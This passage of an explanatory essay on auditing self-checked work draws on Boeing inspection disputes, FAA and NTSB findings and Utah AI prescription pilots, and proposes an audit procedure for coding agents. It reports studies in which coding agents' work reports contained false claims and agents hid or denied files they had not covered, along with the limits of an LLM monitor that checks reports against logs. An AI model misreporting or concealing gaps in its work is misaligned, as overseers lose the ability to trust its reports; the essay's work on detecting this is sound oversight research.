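| Defects expected in 200 passed items | about 5 | about 13 | about 2 |

Looking more closely at the flagged items doesn't show whether the checker got worse or the work got better, because slightly more than half of them are good in both cases. A random audit of 200 items that passed is more useful, since it should find about 13 defects if the checker got worse and about two if the work got better. Treating seven or more defects as a sign of a worse checker would give the wrong answer about 2% of the time if the checker got worse and less than 1% of the time if the work got better.

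This assumes the audit is accurate. An auditor with the same 80% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate would report about 20 defects in one case and 11 or 12 in the other, where most of the reports would be false. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported defect before counting it.

### Boeing's case for fewer inspectors

Boeing's inspectors raised this problem when the company planned to remove up to 900 of their jobs. Gates reported the dispute in early 2019 in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*. Boeing wanted to rely less on a second person checking each mechanic's work. It was redesigning tasks to make mistakes less likely and introducing tools that recorded quality automatically. Boeing said it would remove checks only where a process was "stable", meaning few defects were found, and would keep them for critical safety operations.

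One inspector objected that "the metrics show improved quality only because the defects aren't being identified". The inspectors and their union also suggested that the company might be artificially reducing the number of reported defects so that more processes would count as stable. Gates gives no direct evidence of this, but the underlying objection is sound, since a low count of reported defects can't by itself justify removing the people who report them.

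Boeing also had auditors from a separate department watch a random sample of jobs as mechanics performed them. In the last three months of 2018, they watched 1,200 of 60,000 jobs that involved electrically grounding aircraft components, which protects an aircraft during a lightning strike. Mechanics did 93% of the watched jobs correctly, below the required 95%. If the true rate had been 95%, the chance of a result this low would have been less than 1 in 500.

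A 7% error rate implies about 4,200 faulty jobs in the quarter. Even the required rate would have allowed 3,000, although Boeing said later checks would ensure that finished aircraft fully conformed. The real error rate may have been higher, because people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching.

Boeing said the system had "worked as designed" because it found the problem. The inspectors took the result as evidence that every job needed checking. The audit supports Boeing's claim that sampling can reveal poor work, and it led to inspectors having to go back to checking these jobs until ten consecutive aircraft met the standard. But the audit doesn't show whether the mechanics' work had got worse, because Gates gives no earlier rate for comparison.

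### Boeing staff who inspected their own work

*New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that some Boeing employees who made parts and sub-assemblies in the Puget Sound area and Salt Lake City still inspected their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest but said the practice could succeed with the right controls on training and surveillance.

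The memo also quotes a Boeing executive on the earlier programme of removing inspections. The executive said the company was "undoing much of what was done" and had not properly considered all the risks. The FAA said that it had found no "subversion of the rules" and that Boeing had corrected the earlier problems.

The memo gives no defect rates for self-inspected work, so it can't show whether outside inspectors would have caught more. It has better evidence that Boeing's mechanics sometimes lacked Juran's conditions. In an audit of the 737 factory in early 2024, the FAA found that:

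- one mechanic had reported a wrong reference in the written instructions, and managers replied that they had no time to fix it
- another measured a gap with a one-inch piece of ruler from his wallet, and had done so for at least three years because he lacked a suitable tool
- a third couldn't take a required measurement but marked the step complete because someone would check it later.

The third case fits Deming's warning about sharing responsibility between checkers. In the second case, a quality inspector had seen the mechanic use the piece of ruler, so an outside inspector was no guarantee either. This evidence concerns final assembly, not the sites where employees inspected their own work. However, a self-check at those sites would need the same instructions and tools.

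The FAA couldn't calculate from its own audits how often Boeing's work failed. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its rules required 54. But inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening that day, and they rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Their database recorded which process they had audited only if they found a problem, so the FAA had no record of the processes that passed.

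### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The accident doesn't show a self-check passing a bad part, although people often cite it in arguments about Boeing's inspections.

The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that workers opened the plug at the factory in September 2023 to allow a repair to nearby rivets, without creating the required record. Others closed it the next day without the four bolts that should have secured it, when none of the technicians assigned to this task were at work. Because there was no record, no one carried out a quality inspection of the closure.

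Boeing's inspectors never had a chance to check the bolts, so raising their catch rate would have made no difference. Auditing a sample of approved jobs wouldn't have helped either, because this job wasn't among them. The remedy is to make the work itself trigger the check. For a coding agent, this means drawing the audit sample from the changes in the files, not from the tasks the agent reports.

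### Audits of work that language models approved

Utah's prescription pilots resemble Company B's scheme, because doctors check less as a system builds up a record. In one pilot, which began in January 2026, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Under the plan, according to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal decision afterwards.

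In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, which means they disagreed with about one in eleven. If that rate continued into the next phase, pharmacies would receive those prescriptions before a doctor objected.

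The true error rate could be higher or lower. The doctors reviewed the system's recommendation, so this was a primed check. They also worked for Doctronic, much as the auditors in Gujarat worked for the plants. And a disagreement doesn't mean that a renewal would have harmed the patient. The state has since begun an independent review.

Nolla Health's newer Utah pilot issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the true error rate could be almost 3%. A schedule based on the number of patients also needs a rule for going back to full review if the doctors find problems.

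Quality engineers have audited language models that turn documents into database records. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reviewers rated facts extracted from vehicle recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 ratings were full marks. Four people rated each fact, so the sample was only 180 facts.

Results were less even on a harder task, in which models summarised and classified research papers. Twenty-one authors checked 45 records of their own work. They rated every summary correct or mostly correct, but gave that rating to only 43% of the data-type classifications for reliability research. An overall pass rate would have hidden this weakness, so Megahed and colleagues recommend checking each field separately. Because the authors volunteered, the percentages are less certain than those from a random sample.

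The engineers then added a second model from another company to classify the same papers, and a larger model to settle disagreements. The first two models agreed on 82% of the classifications that allowed only one answer. Agreement leaves fewer cases for the larger model, but errors that both models share go undetected. An audit should therefore include cases where they agree.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from Yang and colleagues' random sample of work reports. 37% of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim, and most of those contained more than one. In a separate collection of cases that users had challenged, the user needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem.

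Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the auditing. Their program, FaithDetector, gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the agent's log and guidance on common types of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, with a 4% false-alarm rate. In one case, FaithDetector flagged a claim that a page had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button.

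These rates may be somewhat better than the true ones, because the researcher who verified the answer key had already seen the labels another researcher gave the reports. The program checks only whether the report matches the log, so an agent that accurately describes bad work will pass.

Some audits need no judgment. Smyth and colleagues, for example, used the agents' logs to list files whose contents an agent had never seen. In a further experiment, they required agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents. The agents were then more likely to cover every file, but when they still left a gap, they hid or denied it in their reports in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

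The log check is useful because agents reported only 2% of seeded defects when they hadn't read all the relevant lines, compared with 83% when they had. But 18% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines, so opening a file doesn't show that the agent read it.

### An audit procedure for agents

Company B's scheme and the audit arithmetic suggest a procedure for letting an agent approve its own work. Evidence from factories and from experiments on models supports the procedure's parts, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure.

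1. Start with one kind of work whose errors are easy to undo. Confirm that the agent has a clear specification, a tool that shows the actual result, and permission to correct the work or stop.
2. Have someone else check everything at first, and qualify the self-check before relying on it.
3. Then audit a random sample of approved work, drawn from the record of actual changes. The auditor should not see the agent's verdict or benefit from a good result, and should record passes as well as failures.
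4. Plant seeded defects in some of the work that the agent checks, and remove them before anyone uses it. These measure the catch rate directly.
5. Plot both the flag rate and the number of defects found in the audit on control charts.
6. Decide in advance which results will bring back full outside checks and what has to happen before those checks end.

Suppose the agent in the running example completes 1,000 items a week. The control limits for flagged items are about 94 and 156, so a fall to 85 is a signal that something has changed. People may overlook it because fewer flagged items can look like good news.

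The weekly audit of 200 approved items normally finds about five defects, and its upper limit is just under 11. If the checker's catch rate fell by half, the audit would have a 77% chance of finding 11 or more in the first week and a 95% chance of doing so at least once in two weeks.

The flag rate could stay the same even as many more defects escape. If the number of defective items rose from 100 to 160 while the catch rate fell from 80% to 52%, the checker would still flag 125 items, but the number of escaped defects would rise from 20 to 77.

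Outside checks could return whenever the errors found in the audit exceed the upper limit or include a single dangerous one. Boeing required ten good aircraft in a row before removing the inspectors again. For an agent, 149 consecutive good items would support the claim that its error rate is below about 2%. This test is demanding, since an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass it only 22% of the time. A larger sample with a few permitted errors would be fairer to a good agent.

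The savings depend on how much work the agent does. Auditing 200 items a week covers 23% of the approved work in this example, slightly more than Company B's first level. At 10,000 items a week, the same audit would cover about 2%. An agent that completes only 50 items a week may need an outside check on most of them for months, because there is too little evidence to justify checking fewer.

Company B certified people one at a time, but sessions that use the same model, tools and instructions are more like one operator working in many places. Auditors can combine results across these sessions to gather evidence faster, but a single weakness can affect all of them. A new model version or a major change to the instructions is more like hiring a new operator, so it makes sense to return to full checks until the agent qualifies again.
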